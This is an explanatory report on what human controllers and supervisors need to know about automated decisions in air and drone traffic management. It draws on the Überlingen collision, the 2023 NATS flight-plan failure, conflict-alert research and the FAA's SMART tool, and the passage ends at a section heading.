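# What Operators Need to Know About Automated Decisions in Air Traffic and Drone Traffic Management

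## What is automated in air and drone traffic management, and who has to be informed?

Air traffic management keeps aircraft moving and a safe distance apart. For crewed aircraft, people still make the decisions. Licensed air traffic controllers on the ground give pilots instructions, and software helps with forecasts and warnings. The authorities preparing for large numbers of drones over cities and near airports expect software to plan, approve and reroute drone flights, while people watch and step in when something goes wrong. What those people need to know depends on how much of the job the software has taken over.

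### The controller's task and its limit

Aviation authorities divide controlled airspace into sectors, each managed by one controller or a small team. A pilot under air traffic control follows a clearance, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines in *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* as an authorisation to proceed under specified conditions, to prevent collisions between known aircraft. The FAA both regulates aviation and runs US air traffic control. The pilot remains the final authority over the aircraft. The controller's first duty, under the FAA's 2014 order, is to separate aircraft and issue safety alerts.

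Separating two aircraft means keeping at least a fixed minimum distance between them. Under the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, that minimum is usually 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) en route and 3 near airports. Aircraft may pass closer than that if they are far enough apart in height. The FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* requires 1,000 feet of vertical separation up to flight level 410 (roughly 41,000 feet) and generally 2,000 feet above it.

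A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, meaning that two aircraft will come closer than the allowed minimum if nothing changes. The controller must notice it some minutes ahead and choose a turn, climb, descent or change of speed that resolves it without creating another. The controller then gives the pilot the instruction, listens to the pilot read it back, and checks that the aircraft follows it. Software in many control centres predicts conflicts, often by calculating the closest point of approach (when two aircraft on their present paths will be nearest each other, and how far apart they will be). Some of this software also proposes a solution, called an advisory, which the controller may accept or reject.

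All this takes attention, and attention usually runs out before airspace does. Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*, explain how the FAA used to turn that fact into a number. The FAA assumed that each aircraft needs 36 seconds of a controller's time, or 0.6 of a minute. If aircraft spend T minutes on average in a sector, then the controller can handle about

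N = T / 0.6

of them at once. A crossing time of six minutes gives ten aircraft. In the table that the FAA published in *Section 8. Monitor Alert Parameter* (2014), crossing times of four to nine minutes give 7 to 15 aircraft, and the baseline stops at 18 however long the crossing takes. Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden, in *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (2021), likewise put the limit of manual control at about 7 to 15 aircraft at the same time.

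The range is a rule of thumb. The number from the formula triggered an alert but did not ban further traffic, and facilities could raise or lower it by three. Hanson and colleagues also point out that 36 seconds cannot be right everywhere. The formula's number is too high where two streams of traffic merge, because each aircraft there needs more attention, and too low where all aircraft fly in the same direction at the same altitude. Crossing times also vary over the day. In one Miami sector, the average for a single hour differed from the twelve-hour average by almost half. The FAA has since replaced the table with a method based on workload, which it developed with the MITRE Corporation and introduced in *N JO 7210.913 Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters*.

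When forecasts show a sector filling up, traffic managers can accept the load for a short time, split the sector or assign a second controller. If that is not enough, they space the aircraft further apart, hold flights on the ground or reroute them. All of these measures except accepting the load either add another person or reduce traffic density.

### Why drones need another arrangement

Neither remedy would help much with drones. In *UTM ConOps v2* (2022), its concept for managing drones at low altitude, the FAA estimates that commercial drones could one day make millions of flights a day, and concludes that it cannot expand its existing infrastructure and staff to serve them at an acceptable cost. If each flight took 36 seconds of a controller's attention, a million flights would take 10,000 hours a day. Controllers spend about four hours per shift controlling traffic, according to the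 FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, so those flights would fill about 2,500 shifts a day. The United States had about 11,000 fully certified controllers in April 2026.

That calculation makes manual control look easier than it would be, because it treats a drone like an airliner crossing a large sector. Airliners move slowly across a controller's screen, but drones over a city would cross it quickly because the distances are short, and the Linköping researchers expect many possible conflicts within a short time. With only a few drones, a manager could give each one its own height or block of air and would hardly need to watch for conflicts. In denser traffic, drones have to share the space, so a person or software must keep working out where each one goes. If software does that, the researchers expect the human manager to have broader tasks: overseeing restricted areas, dealing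 with contingencies and watching the overall load.

The general name for such an arrangement is UTM, for uncrewed aircraft system traffic management. NASA conceived it in 2013, and in the FAA's version the work falls to several parties:

- The FAA keeps its authority over the airspace, sets the rules and publishes restrictions as they arise. Its controllers do not manage the flights, and they provide no services to drones below 400 feet.
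- The drone operator, the person or company running the flights, plans them, shares the plans with others and answers for them. A remote pilot in command is responsible for the safety of each flight. One person may be both.
- Service suppliers, mostly private companies, connect the operators. Their software exchanges flight plans over the internet, looks for clashes between them, checks whether drones keep to their plans and passes on changes in the airspace. An operator may also provide these services for itself.
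- A data link run by the FAA carries restrictions out to the suppliers and lets the agency look up active or past drone flights. Outsiders get no direct access to its own systems.

Suppliers exchange plans called operational intents, which describe each flight as volumes of airspace with start and end times. Drones that fly beyond the remote pilot's sight depend on these exchanges because nobody on the ground can see and avoid other traffic for them. Pilots of crewed aircraft can choose to take part, either by only viewing the drones' plans or by also sharing their own.

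Since 2018, an automated FAA service has approved drone flights near airports in near real time, but much else is unsettled. The final American rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Europe is developing its own form of drone traffic management, called U-space, and China is developing another. No standard design is generally recognized yet, but the designs all rely on a high level of automation from the start, according to Zou and Borst (2026) in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*.

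The FAA lists itself, the operator, the remote pilot, public safety bodies and the general public as participants, but nobody who oversees the automated traffic as a whole. Zou and Borst, of Delft University of Technology, argue that someone must do this, at least in the controlled zones around airports, because drones and crewed aircraft share the air there and no automation is yet fully safe and reliable. That person, who may or may not be a controller, can be called a "UTM supervisor".

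### Who needs to know what

An en-route controller works some minutes ahead and needs the software's predictions for the aircraft in one sector early enough to give an instruction. A tower controller looks after the runways and the air close to the airport, so the main question about drones is whether any will be near an arriving or departing aircraft. Traffic flow managers work with numbers of aircraft rather than single flights. Under the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, they look at least one hour ahead, and preferably between one and a half and two and a half hours. Their forecasts use filed flight plans where these exist and past patterns where they don't, so it helps a flow manager to know which of the two a red warning is based on.

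The UTM supervisor has the widest view of the traffic and the least contact with any one aircraft. The drone operator follows a few flights closely, but also needs to know about other people's plans and any restrictions that appear while those flights are in the air.

The information they might all want falls into six kinds. Suppose UTM software reroutes a parcel drone near an airport because an ambulance helicopter is about to take off.

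| Kind of information | In the example |
|---|---|
| The plan | The drone will turn left in 20 seconds and circle for two minutes |
| The intention behind it | To let the helicopter leave first, then carry on to the delivery address |
| The constraints | A closed area to the north; battery for nine more minutes |
| The reasons | A right turn would have taken the drone under the landing path |
| The uncertainty | With this wind, the drone may finish its circle up to 40 seconds late |
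| The system's own health | Position reports from this drone are arriving ten seconds old |

A tower controller who sees only a drone's plan cannot tell why the drone is turning or whether it will turn back. If the controller also knows that the turn is intended to keep clear of a departing helicopter, they can guess what the drone will do if the departure is delayed. Zou and Borst recommend that supervisors know both where the drones are going and what the UTM system's goals are. They also recommend showing safety metrics such as the closest point of approach.

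The system's own health may be the hardest of the six to report. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018), Bill Kaliardos of the FAA said that everyone would like automation to give warning before it fails. He doubted that it could do so reliably, because failure often comes from circumstances outside the software, and software has little information about the wider situation. A system can easily flag stale position reports, but not a kind of traffic its designers never considered.

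### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Researchers deciding what to show on a controller's or supervisor's screen often start from Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, which has three levels. For example, a controller perceives that two aircraft are at the same height, understands that their paths cross, and projects that they will be four miles apart in six minutes. Each level depends on the one before, and only the projection gives the controller time to act.

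In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues built on this with the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. The "agent" is the automated system, and the model sorts what the system should show into three levels that match Endsley's. Zou and Borst summarise these levels as basic information, rationale and outcomes. In the parcel drone example, the basic information includes the plan, the intention and the state of the data. The rationale includes the closed area, the battery and the objection to a right turn. The outcomes include where the drone and the helicopter will be in two minutes, and how far off that forecast could be.

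Zou and Borst find that the model's three levels do not explicitly cover how the software reached its decision. People may want to know this when automation fails or does something odd. Zou and Borst therefore separate operational transparency, which concerns the solution and its expected result, from engineering transparency, which concerns how the algorithm works.

Showing people more matters partly because they cannot be trusted to stay alert and take over when needed. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, explained why in 1983. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, and leave the person to monitor the machine and take over when it cannot handle a case. Those cases are the hardest, and the person now has less practice and has not been following events closely.

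Endsley told the National Academies workshop that decades of research show that as automation becomes more extensive and more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take manual control. This out-of-the-loop problem persists as automation improves because people have little reason to check a system that almost never fails. Amy Pritchett of Pennsylvania State University told the same workshop that people are poor monitors, and that present designs often make a person responsible for an outcome without the matching authority to act. Kathy Abbott of the FAA recalled the US Navy's attempt at more autonomous ships, which needed more crew than planned, and more senior crew.

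Much of that discussion concerned flying drones, where an operator may be able to take the controls. A traffic supervisor has less chance of taking over. Zou and Borst write that people who cannot follow what automation is doing may either obey it blindly or stop trusting it and do everything by hand. A controller with ten aircraft in a sector can still work by hand, but a supervisor with several hundred drones over a city cannot, and without better information can only trust the software or stop the traffic.

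## What happened when people and automated systems did not know each other's plans?

In July 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany. A collision-avoidance system in the cockpits and a controller on the ground had each given instructions to keep them apart, but the controller did not know what the system's instructions were. In August 2023 the software that processes Britain's flight plans shut itself down, and engineers needed more than four hours to find out why. Investigators traced both events partly to staffing, procedures and design, so better information alone might not have prevented either.

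### The collision at Überlingen

Large airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, TCAS, which works without any equipment on the ground. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes how it operates. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, works out their paths and recalculates every second the time left until the closest point of approach. At cruising height, it warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before that point and, at about 35 seconds, issues an instruction to climb or descend, known as a resolution advisory. The TCAS units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

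On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 freighter was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two. Both were at flight level 360 (about 36,000 feet), on paths that crossed at right angles near the town of Überlingen. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. The BFU reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings.

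| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to flight level 350 |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend, descend". The captain starts down about two seconds later | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the pilot starts down | Controller finishes speaking |
| 21:34:59 | | Copilot points out the "climb" instruction. The captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
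| 21:35:00 | | | A conflict alert sounds, but nobody notices it |
| 21:35:03 | | Crew acknowledges and keeps descending | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "increase descent" | | |
| 21:35:13 | | Captain searches for the Boeing on the right | Controller reports traffic on the right, but the Boeing is on the left |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports "TCAS descent" | | Controller does not hear the report |
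| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb". The copilot points this out | Radar shows the Boeing's descent clearly for the first time |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people aboard died. Either the TCAS instructions or the controller's instruction would probably have prevented the collision alone. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, showed that the first TCAS instructions would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU also judged that the controller's instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also told the Boeing to descend.

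The Tupolev crew had contradictory rules. Their operations manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, and international rules gave pilots some discretion. None of these documents made it clear enough that a TCAS instruction had to take priority.

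TCAS also could not recover once the crew had done the opposite of what it instructed. The version on board could reverse its instructions, but only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. Both aircraft were descending at almost the same height, so they never met the conditions for a reversal. EUROCONTROL found that a modification developed before the accident would have triggered a reversal, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing crew had followed it.

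### What the controller could not see

TCAS sent nothing to the controller's screen, so he could learn of its instructions only from the pilots or from a change in altitude on radar. The Boeing crew reported their instruction 23 seconds after TCAS issued it. The captain was flying alone when it came, because the copilot had gone to the lavatory, and the radio frequency was then busy. When the crew did report, both pilots spoke at once, and part of their message overlapped with a third aircraft's call to the next workstation.

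The radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing at flight level 359, within the normal tolerance for an aircraft in level flight. By the next update, the controller had seen the Tupolev begin to descend, considered the problem solved and turned to the third aircraft, a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen. He was handling the Airbus from a second workstation, which used a different frequency and a radar map at a different scale.

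Technicians were changing the layout of the sectors that night, which had degraded several ground functions:

- The radar was in a fallback mode that no longer matched aircraft automatically to their flight plans. The minimum separation had therefore risen from 5 to 7 nautical miles.
- The visual short-term conflict alert, which normally warns two minutes before aircraft come too close, was unavailable. The screen gave no indication of this, and the controller did not know.
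- An audible version still worked, but it sounded only once the aircraft were within 6.5 nautical miles of each other.
- The main telephone lines were off until 21:34:37, and the backup had a fault. The controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen about the Airbus.

A control centre in Karlsruhe had a working conflict alert, which went off at 21:33:24, more than two minutes before the collision. Controllers there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich and could not get through.

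The BFU concluded that a visual alert in Zurich would have drawn the controller's attention in time to keep the aircraft properly separated, and TCAS would then never have intervened. The controller therefore lacked important information well before TCAS issued any instruction, because he did not know that his own conflict alert was off.

The controller was also working alone because the other controller on the roster had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. He had to plan and separate traffic, guide the Airbus in, and take on some of a supervisor's duties. The BFU identified the late detection of the conflict and the Tupolev crew's descent against TCAS instructions as the immediate causes. It listed the night staffing and the inconsistent TCAS rules as systemic causes.

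It recommended that pilots obey TCAS whatever a controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous, and that Zurich always have at least two controllers on active duty. It also recommended that workstations show when the conflict alert is unavailable, and that the audible warning continue until the controller acknowledges it.

### Should controllers see TCAS instructions?

In 2004 the BFU also asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to start developing an automatic "downlink" that would show air traffic controllers the instructions TCAS gives pilots. Controllers would no longer depend on a pilot finding time to speak during an emergency manoeuvre. EUROCONTROL had begun to study the idea the year before.

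The delay was also a problem beyond Überlingen. Kaminski-Morrow reported in FlightGlobal on research that the British company QinetiQ did for EUROCONTROL. In fewer than 40% of documented cases, controllers learned of a TCAS instruction before the aircraft had noticeably deviated. With a downlink, they could detect 95% of instructions within about eight seconds.

At Überlingen, a downlink with an eight-second delay would have reached the controller at 21:35:04, just after he began repeating his instruction to descend. That would probably have been too late to stop him from giving the instruction, but it would have left him about 28 seconds to withdraw it. The downlink might also have kept his attention on the two aircraft. The BFU was not certain that the controller could at that stage have found an instruction in time that would surely have prevented the collision, even if he had recognised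 that both aircraft were descending.

Some objections to the downlink concern responsibility. Under the ICAO procedures in force in 2002, a controller had to stop influencing an aircraft's path once its pilot reported a TCAS instruction. With a downlink, the controller knows about the instruction before the pilot reports it. ATC Watcher, a pseudonymous controller writing on a pilots' forum (*TCAS philosophies*, 2007), cited average delays of about 9 seconds by downlink and 29 seconds by voice, and argued that the controller would still be responsible for the aircraft during the 20 seconds in between. A forum post is weak evidence for the figures, but it follows from the rules that the controller would remain responsible until the pilot's report.

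Another post in *TCAS philosophies* describes the risk that TCAS reverses an instruction while the controller's screen still shows the old one. A controller who saw "climb" might then plan for a climb when the aircraft was already descending. The display could reduce this risk by showing that TCAS has issued an instruction but not its direction, though the controller would then have to wait for the radar to show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The same post also argues for the downlink, on the grounds that it is bad practice for controllers to prefer not to know about something that affects a flight.

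The paper *Thinking about downlink of resolution advisories from airborne collision avoidance systems* recommends keeping the information as simple as possible, preferably on an existing type of display. In late 2005, EUROCONTROL tested simplified TCAS instructions on 12 controllers from four centres (*RADE-2A Experimental Report*, 2007). In May 2006 it presented the results of its wider study to 69 people in Brussels. According to its *RA Downlink Workshop Report*, they agreed that a downlink had a benefit, but also "potential problems and grey areas".

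Later trials did not settle the matter. SESAR JU's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014), from the European partnership for air traffic research, reports that simulations in Langen, Germany, confirmed that the display was feasible but were inconclusive about its contribution to safety, its design and the best procedure for using it. The simulators could not reproduce authentic TCAS instructions, so the researchers collected no quantitative results, and SESAR called for more research. An article on the EUROCONTROL study, *Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study (FARADS) Project*, last modified in March 2025, describes the downlink as technically feasible and says only that it "may deliver safety benefits".

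### The British flight-plan failure of 2023

At Überlingen, TCAS had produced a correct instruction that the controller needed to know about. When a British system stopped on 28 August 2023, there was no such decision to pass on. Engineers could see that the system had stopped, but they could not tell why from its messages.

NATS, the main British air traffic control provider, uses its flight planning system to prepare flight plans for its controllers. An independent panel investigated the system's failure for the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, and published its findings in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). An airline's flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. EUROCONTROL adds more waypoints and sends the plan to NATS, whose software identifies the part of the route in British airspace. The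 software searches for the entry point and then the exit point, and it accepts an exit point only if its name also appears in the airline's original plan.

The plan that stopped the system was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and it complied fully with international rules. The software found the point where the flight would enter British airspace, then searched for the exit point. It rejected the first two candidates because EUROCONTROL had added them. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The airline's plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software treated the two as the same place, which put the flight's exit from British airspace long before its entry.

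This raised a "critical exception", and the system disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. A backup took over immediately. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so when it received the same plan, it failed the same way and disconnected too. This all took about 20 seconds. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware failures and broken connections.

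Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, while the software handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. Controllers also had about four hours of processed flight data stored.

### Why the diagnosis took so long

The failure triggered an alarm and left a message in the fault log. The most specialised NATS engineer on the case did not recognise the message and needed the manufacturer to interpret it. Restarting the software didn't help, because a separate message system still held the faulty plan at the front of its queue and would remove it only after receiving confirmation that processing was complete. Each time engineers restored the connection, the message system sent the plan again and the software stopped again. According to the panel, the engineers did not clearly understand the state of this queue and lacked clear documentation of how the systems were connected.

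The first engineer tried a restart at 08:59, 27 minutes after the failure. A more specialised colleague, who was on call at home because it was a public holiday, tried to fix the problem remotely and reached the site only at 11:47. NATS contacted its design expert at 11:53 and was on a call with the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, by 12:39, seven minutes after the stored flight data had run out. At 12:58, almost four and a half hours after the failure, the manufacturer told engineers to isolate the flight plan responsible. It estimated that it had found the solution within 30 minutes of being contacted. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last flight restrictions ended at 18:03.

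The panel blamed the fault message along with the on-call arrangements, an escalation procedure that delayed the call for expert help, the lack of a single person in charge of the incident, and trouble verifying an engineer's password. A message that identified the flight plan and the impossible route could have given the first engineer a much better place to start. It is uncertain how much time this would have saved, since someone would still have had to know how to remove the plan from the queue.

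The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, about 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least another 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. Airlines and airports struggled to plan their response because information reached them late. NATS held its first conference call with them more than three hours after the failure, and some regional airports learned of the problem from BBC News. There were no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure, because NATS had restricted traffic to what its controllers could handle safely.

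NATS argued that it was safest for the software to halt processing and call an engineer, because the software could not detect whether one plan was faulty or many. The panel disagreed and said the design should have done more to contain a bad plan, for instance by setting it aside.

Testing in June 2024 strengthened the panel's case. NATS found that the original 2018 software had a check that would have detected the nonsensical result, sent that one plan to staff for manual processing and let the system continue with the rest. The manufacturer's 2021 rewrite of the software did not include this check, which NATS had not known about.

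The panel made 34 recommendations, many of them about passengers' rights and care. Those closest to the failure asked NATS to:

- review how it tests software and where it relies on identical software in a main system and its backup;
- match the engineers on site to the demands of air traffic, and improve its arrangements for working through a failure;
- warn airlines and airports earlier of possible disruption and update them often.

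It also called for regular industry-wide rehearsals of major incidents. None of the 34 recommendations specifically asks for clearer fault messages, but the CAA said it would work with NATS to make sure the system can keep running when it meets processing errors that nobody specified in advance.

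## What do the tools in daily use tell air traffic controllers?

The conflict alert that was unavailable in Zurich on the night of the Überlingen collision is a simple tool that predicts conflicts a couple of minutes ahead. Many control centres also have conflict probes, which predict conflicts about 20 minutes ahead and let controllers test a plan before giving it to a pilot. Since September 2026 the FAA has also had SMART, an AI-supported system that recommends changes to routes and schedules hours or days in advance. Longer-range forecasts are less certain and harder to check against the radar, so the people who use them depend more on knowing what they are based on.

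### Conflict alerts

A short-term conflict alert is the last warning that ground equipment gives a controller before two aircraft come too close. After each radar update, the software uses every aircraft's position, height, speed and direction to project its path forward, usually in a straight line. It then checks whether any pair will come closer than set limits both horizontally and vertically. If the prediction persists, the labels of the two aircraft flash or change colour, and in some centres a sound plays. Some versions have a second, more urgent stage when little time or distance remains.

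The alert shows the controller which two aircraft are involved and roughly how urgent the problem is, but not what caused it or how to solve it. This is reasonable with two minutes left, because an explanation takes time to read and the radar screen already shows the two aircraft.

The straight-line assumption produces many unnecessary alerts. Suppose an aircraft is climbing through flight level 320 at 2,000 feet a minute towards another that is flying level at 350. At that rate, it would reach the second aircraft's height in a minute and a half, so the alert sounds. But the controller has cleared the first aircraft only to flight level 340, where it will level off with the required 1,000 feet to spare. Some systems avoid this by using the cleared level, if the controller has entered it.

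EUROCONTROL distinguishes two kinds of unwanted alert. A false alert comes from bad data, such as a radar reflection that looks like a second aircraft. A nuisance alert follows the software's rules but is of no use to the controller, as with the climbing aircraft. Many researchers call both kinds false alerts.

### Conflict probes and trial plans

The MITRE Corporation developed the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) for the FAA's en-route centres, partly to help controllers decide whether they could grant a pilot's request for a different route or height. The FAA later moved URET's functions into the En Route Decision Support Tool, which is part of the centres' current computer system.

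A probe of this kind predicts conflicts between aircraft up to about 20 minutes ahead by combining the flight plan with radar positions, forecast winds and data on how each type of aircraft climbs and descends. Red marks a pair predicted to pass closer than the minimum separation. Yellow marks a pair predicted to pass further apart, but still close enough to conflict if the prediction is slightly wrong.

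The yellow category matters because small prediction errors grow over time. If the forecast wind along an aircraft's path is wrong by 10 knots, the predicted position is off by a third of a nautical mile after two minutes and by 3.3 nautical miles after 20 minutes, which is two-thirds of the usual en-route separation minimum. The colours give controllers some idea of this uncertainty, but not a probability.

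The controller can also ask the tool about a change that nobody has made yet, known as a trial plan:

1. The controller selects an aircraft and enters a new height or route. The aircraft's actual flight plan stays as it is.
2. The software calculates the new path and compares it with the paths of other aircraft and with restricted airspace.
3. The screen shows any predicted problems in the same colours as ordinary alerts.
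4. If the result is acceptable, the controller gives the pilot the clearance and enters the change. If not, the controller tries something else.

The FAA's handbook for controllers, *Air Traffic Control* (Order JO 7110.65), instructs them to evaluate the probe's alerts as early as practical and, when they have time, to use trial plans to check solutions and pilots' requests. It also requires them to keep the information in the system current. Controllers have less time to type updates when they are busy, but if they turn an aircraft by radio without entering the turn, the probe keeps predicting conflicts along the old route.

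The British version, iFACTS, has been in use at the NATS control centre in Swanwick since 2011 and looks up to 18 minutes ahead. Controllers enter their clearances electronically instead of writing them on paper strips, so the software can base its predictions on what each aircraft has permission to do. One display plots pairs of aircraft by how soon they will meet and how close they will come, so the controller can quickly see which pair needs attention first. Controllers can try out a clearance before issuing it, and the system warns them if an aircraft departs from its clearance.

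Controllers don't need to be told the reason for a trial plan because they devise it themselves. The software supplies only the expected result.

### Do frequent false alerts make controllers respond less?

People who hear many false alarms may start to ignore them or respond late, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in recordings from American en-route centres. They analysed the aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts to work out which alerts were real and what the controllers did.

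About 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%. Controllers in centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that these controllers were ignoring real alerts or responding more slowly. The controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came on. The researchers concluded that the false alerts had not produced a cry-wolf effect and that the FAA did not need to change the alerting software substantially.

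This is better evidence than a laboratory study would give, because the controllers were handling real traffic. But it compares centres that may also differ in their traffic and habits, and recordings cannot show what a controller noticed. Real alerts that go unanswered are also rare, so a sample of 495 could easily miss a small effect.

In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the FAA, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) also examined recorded alerts. They found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, and that when they did act, they had often started before the alert. A controller who has already solved the problem gains little from even a correct alert, so an unanswered alert is poor evidence that the controller has stopped paying attention.

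Controllers probably tolerate so many false alerts partly because they can check each one quickly. The alert points to two aircraft, and the controller can see both on the radar and knows their clearances. It is harder to notice when the tool fails to give a warning. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a conflict-detection aid in a simulator. The aid improved their performance and reduced their workload while it was reliable. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without it.

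False alerts can also do harm by leading managers to disable a warning, even if controllers cope with the alerts. The clearest case involves a related tool that warns controllers when an aircraft is too close to the ground. The FAA had disabled this warning in nearly all the airspace around Guam's airport to stop nuisance alerts. In August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill on its approach there, and 228 people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2000), in *Controlled Flight into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801*, attributed the accident mainly to the crew but listed the disabled warning as a contributing factor.

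### How SMART differs

In June 2026 the FAA awarded the company Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), according to *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026). The FAA began limited use of SMART on 21 September with flights at Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and at Baltimore/Washington. It then added the centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, and on 10 November announced an expansion to all 22 en-route centres.

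Controllers still separate the aircraft. The FAA's SMART tool lets agency staff consider changes to schedules and routes hours or days in advance, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026). FLYING's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reports that officials hoped it would eventually predict conditions up to six months ahead. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems and identifies "potential conflicts before they occur". "Conflicts" there seems to cover not only predicted losses of separation but also clashes between airlines' schedules and the capacity of airports or airspace.

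A conflict alert goes straight to the controller who has to act on it, but a SMART recommendation passes through several offices first. Any of those offices could leave out the reason for the recommendation or any doubt about it.

### The path of a SMART recommendation

SMART uses about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. The FAA calls the result a "comprehensive visualization" (quoted in Klawans, 2026, *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*). It shows aircraft paths, how much traffic the airspace can handle, and where storms or crowding are likely to cause trouble. SMART also recommends schedules and routes, and it updates its forecasts and recommendations through the day.

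The specialists who first receive a recommendation can therefore see at least part of the reason for it, such as a storm or overloaded airspace. The FAA's fact sheet does not mention whether the software identifies which data led to a particular recommendation. It also does not mention probabilities, ranges or any other measure of a forecast's uncertainty.

These specialists work at a SMART centre in Washington. They review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, according to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026). The FAA makes them responsible for validating each recommendation before it goes further, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). This is probably the best point to catch a bad recommendation, because the specialists have both the data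 and the time to review it. But the public accounts do not explain what validation involves, what would lead a specialist to reject a recommendation, or whether specialists record their reasons for passing one on.

The command centre sends the recommendation to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace. Its managers are also due to use a separate system, FMDS, which the FAA says estimates current and expected traffic flows and capacity limits. Comparing the two forecasts could expose an error in one of them. The available descriptions do not cover what the command centre should do if the forecasts disagree, or whether it tells the local facility.

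Finally, a manager at the local facility decides whether to act. Suppose the recommendation is to move 12 afternoon flights off a busy route. If the reason is a thunderstorm, the manager can check the latest radar and drop the plan if the storm has turned away. If the reason is a shortage of controllers, the manager may know that a colleague has since agreed to come in. The manager might move all 12 flights if congestion is nearly certain, but wait an hour if it is only slightly more likely than not. To make these decisions, the manager needs to know the reason for the recommendation and the likelihood of congestion, as well as which flights to move. Neither the fact sheet nor the press accounts specify how much of this information the manager receives.

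The accounts even differ on who makes the last decision. Describing the November expansion in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, Pope and Ryan (2026) write that local managers decide. Klawans cites a New York Times report that controllers can "heed or ignore" the recommendations. Pope and Ryan are the better guide because they describe the process in more detail, but a controller may still want to refuse a change that a manager has accepted, because the controller will have to keep the aircraft apart if the change sends more of them into an already busy sector.

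The public documents also do not state whether information from local managers gets back to the specialists. A local manager who rejects a recommendation may have information the software lacks. Unless someone records the reason and sends it to the specialists, SMART may keep making the same unsuitable recommendation.

### The reported results

By 10 November, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, according to the FAA. That totals about 30 hours of flying and a little over 14,000 gallons. SMART had launched 50 days earlier, so it helped reroute an average of between three and four flights a day.

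These figures suggest that some recommendations were useful, but they cover only flights that the FAA did reroute. They do not include how many recommendations SMART made, how many of those people rejected, or how many turned out badly. They also do not show what traffic managers would have done without SMART, since rerouting flights around weather and congestion was already part of their job. The savings to the rerouted flights could also have come with delays to other flights.

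The FAA gave The Dallas Morning News one example, a cargo flight to Dallas-Fort Worth for which SMART had recommended a shorter, faster route. The agency did not identify the flight, according to the report that Slashdot quotes.

### The dispute over testing and training

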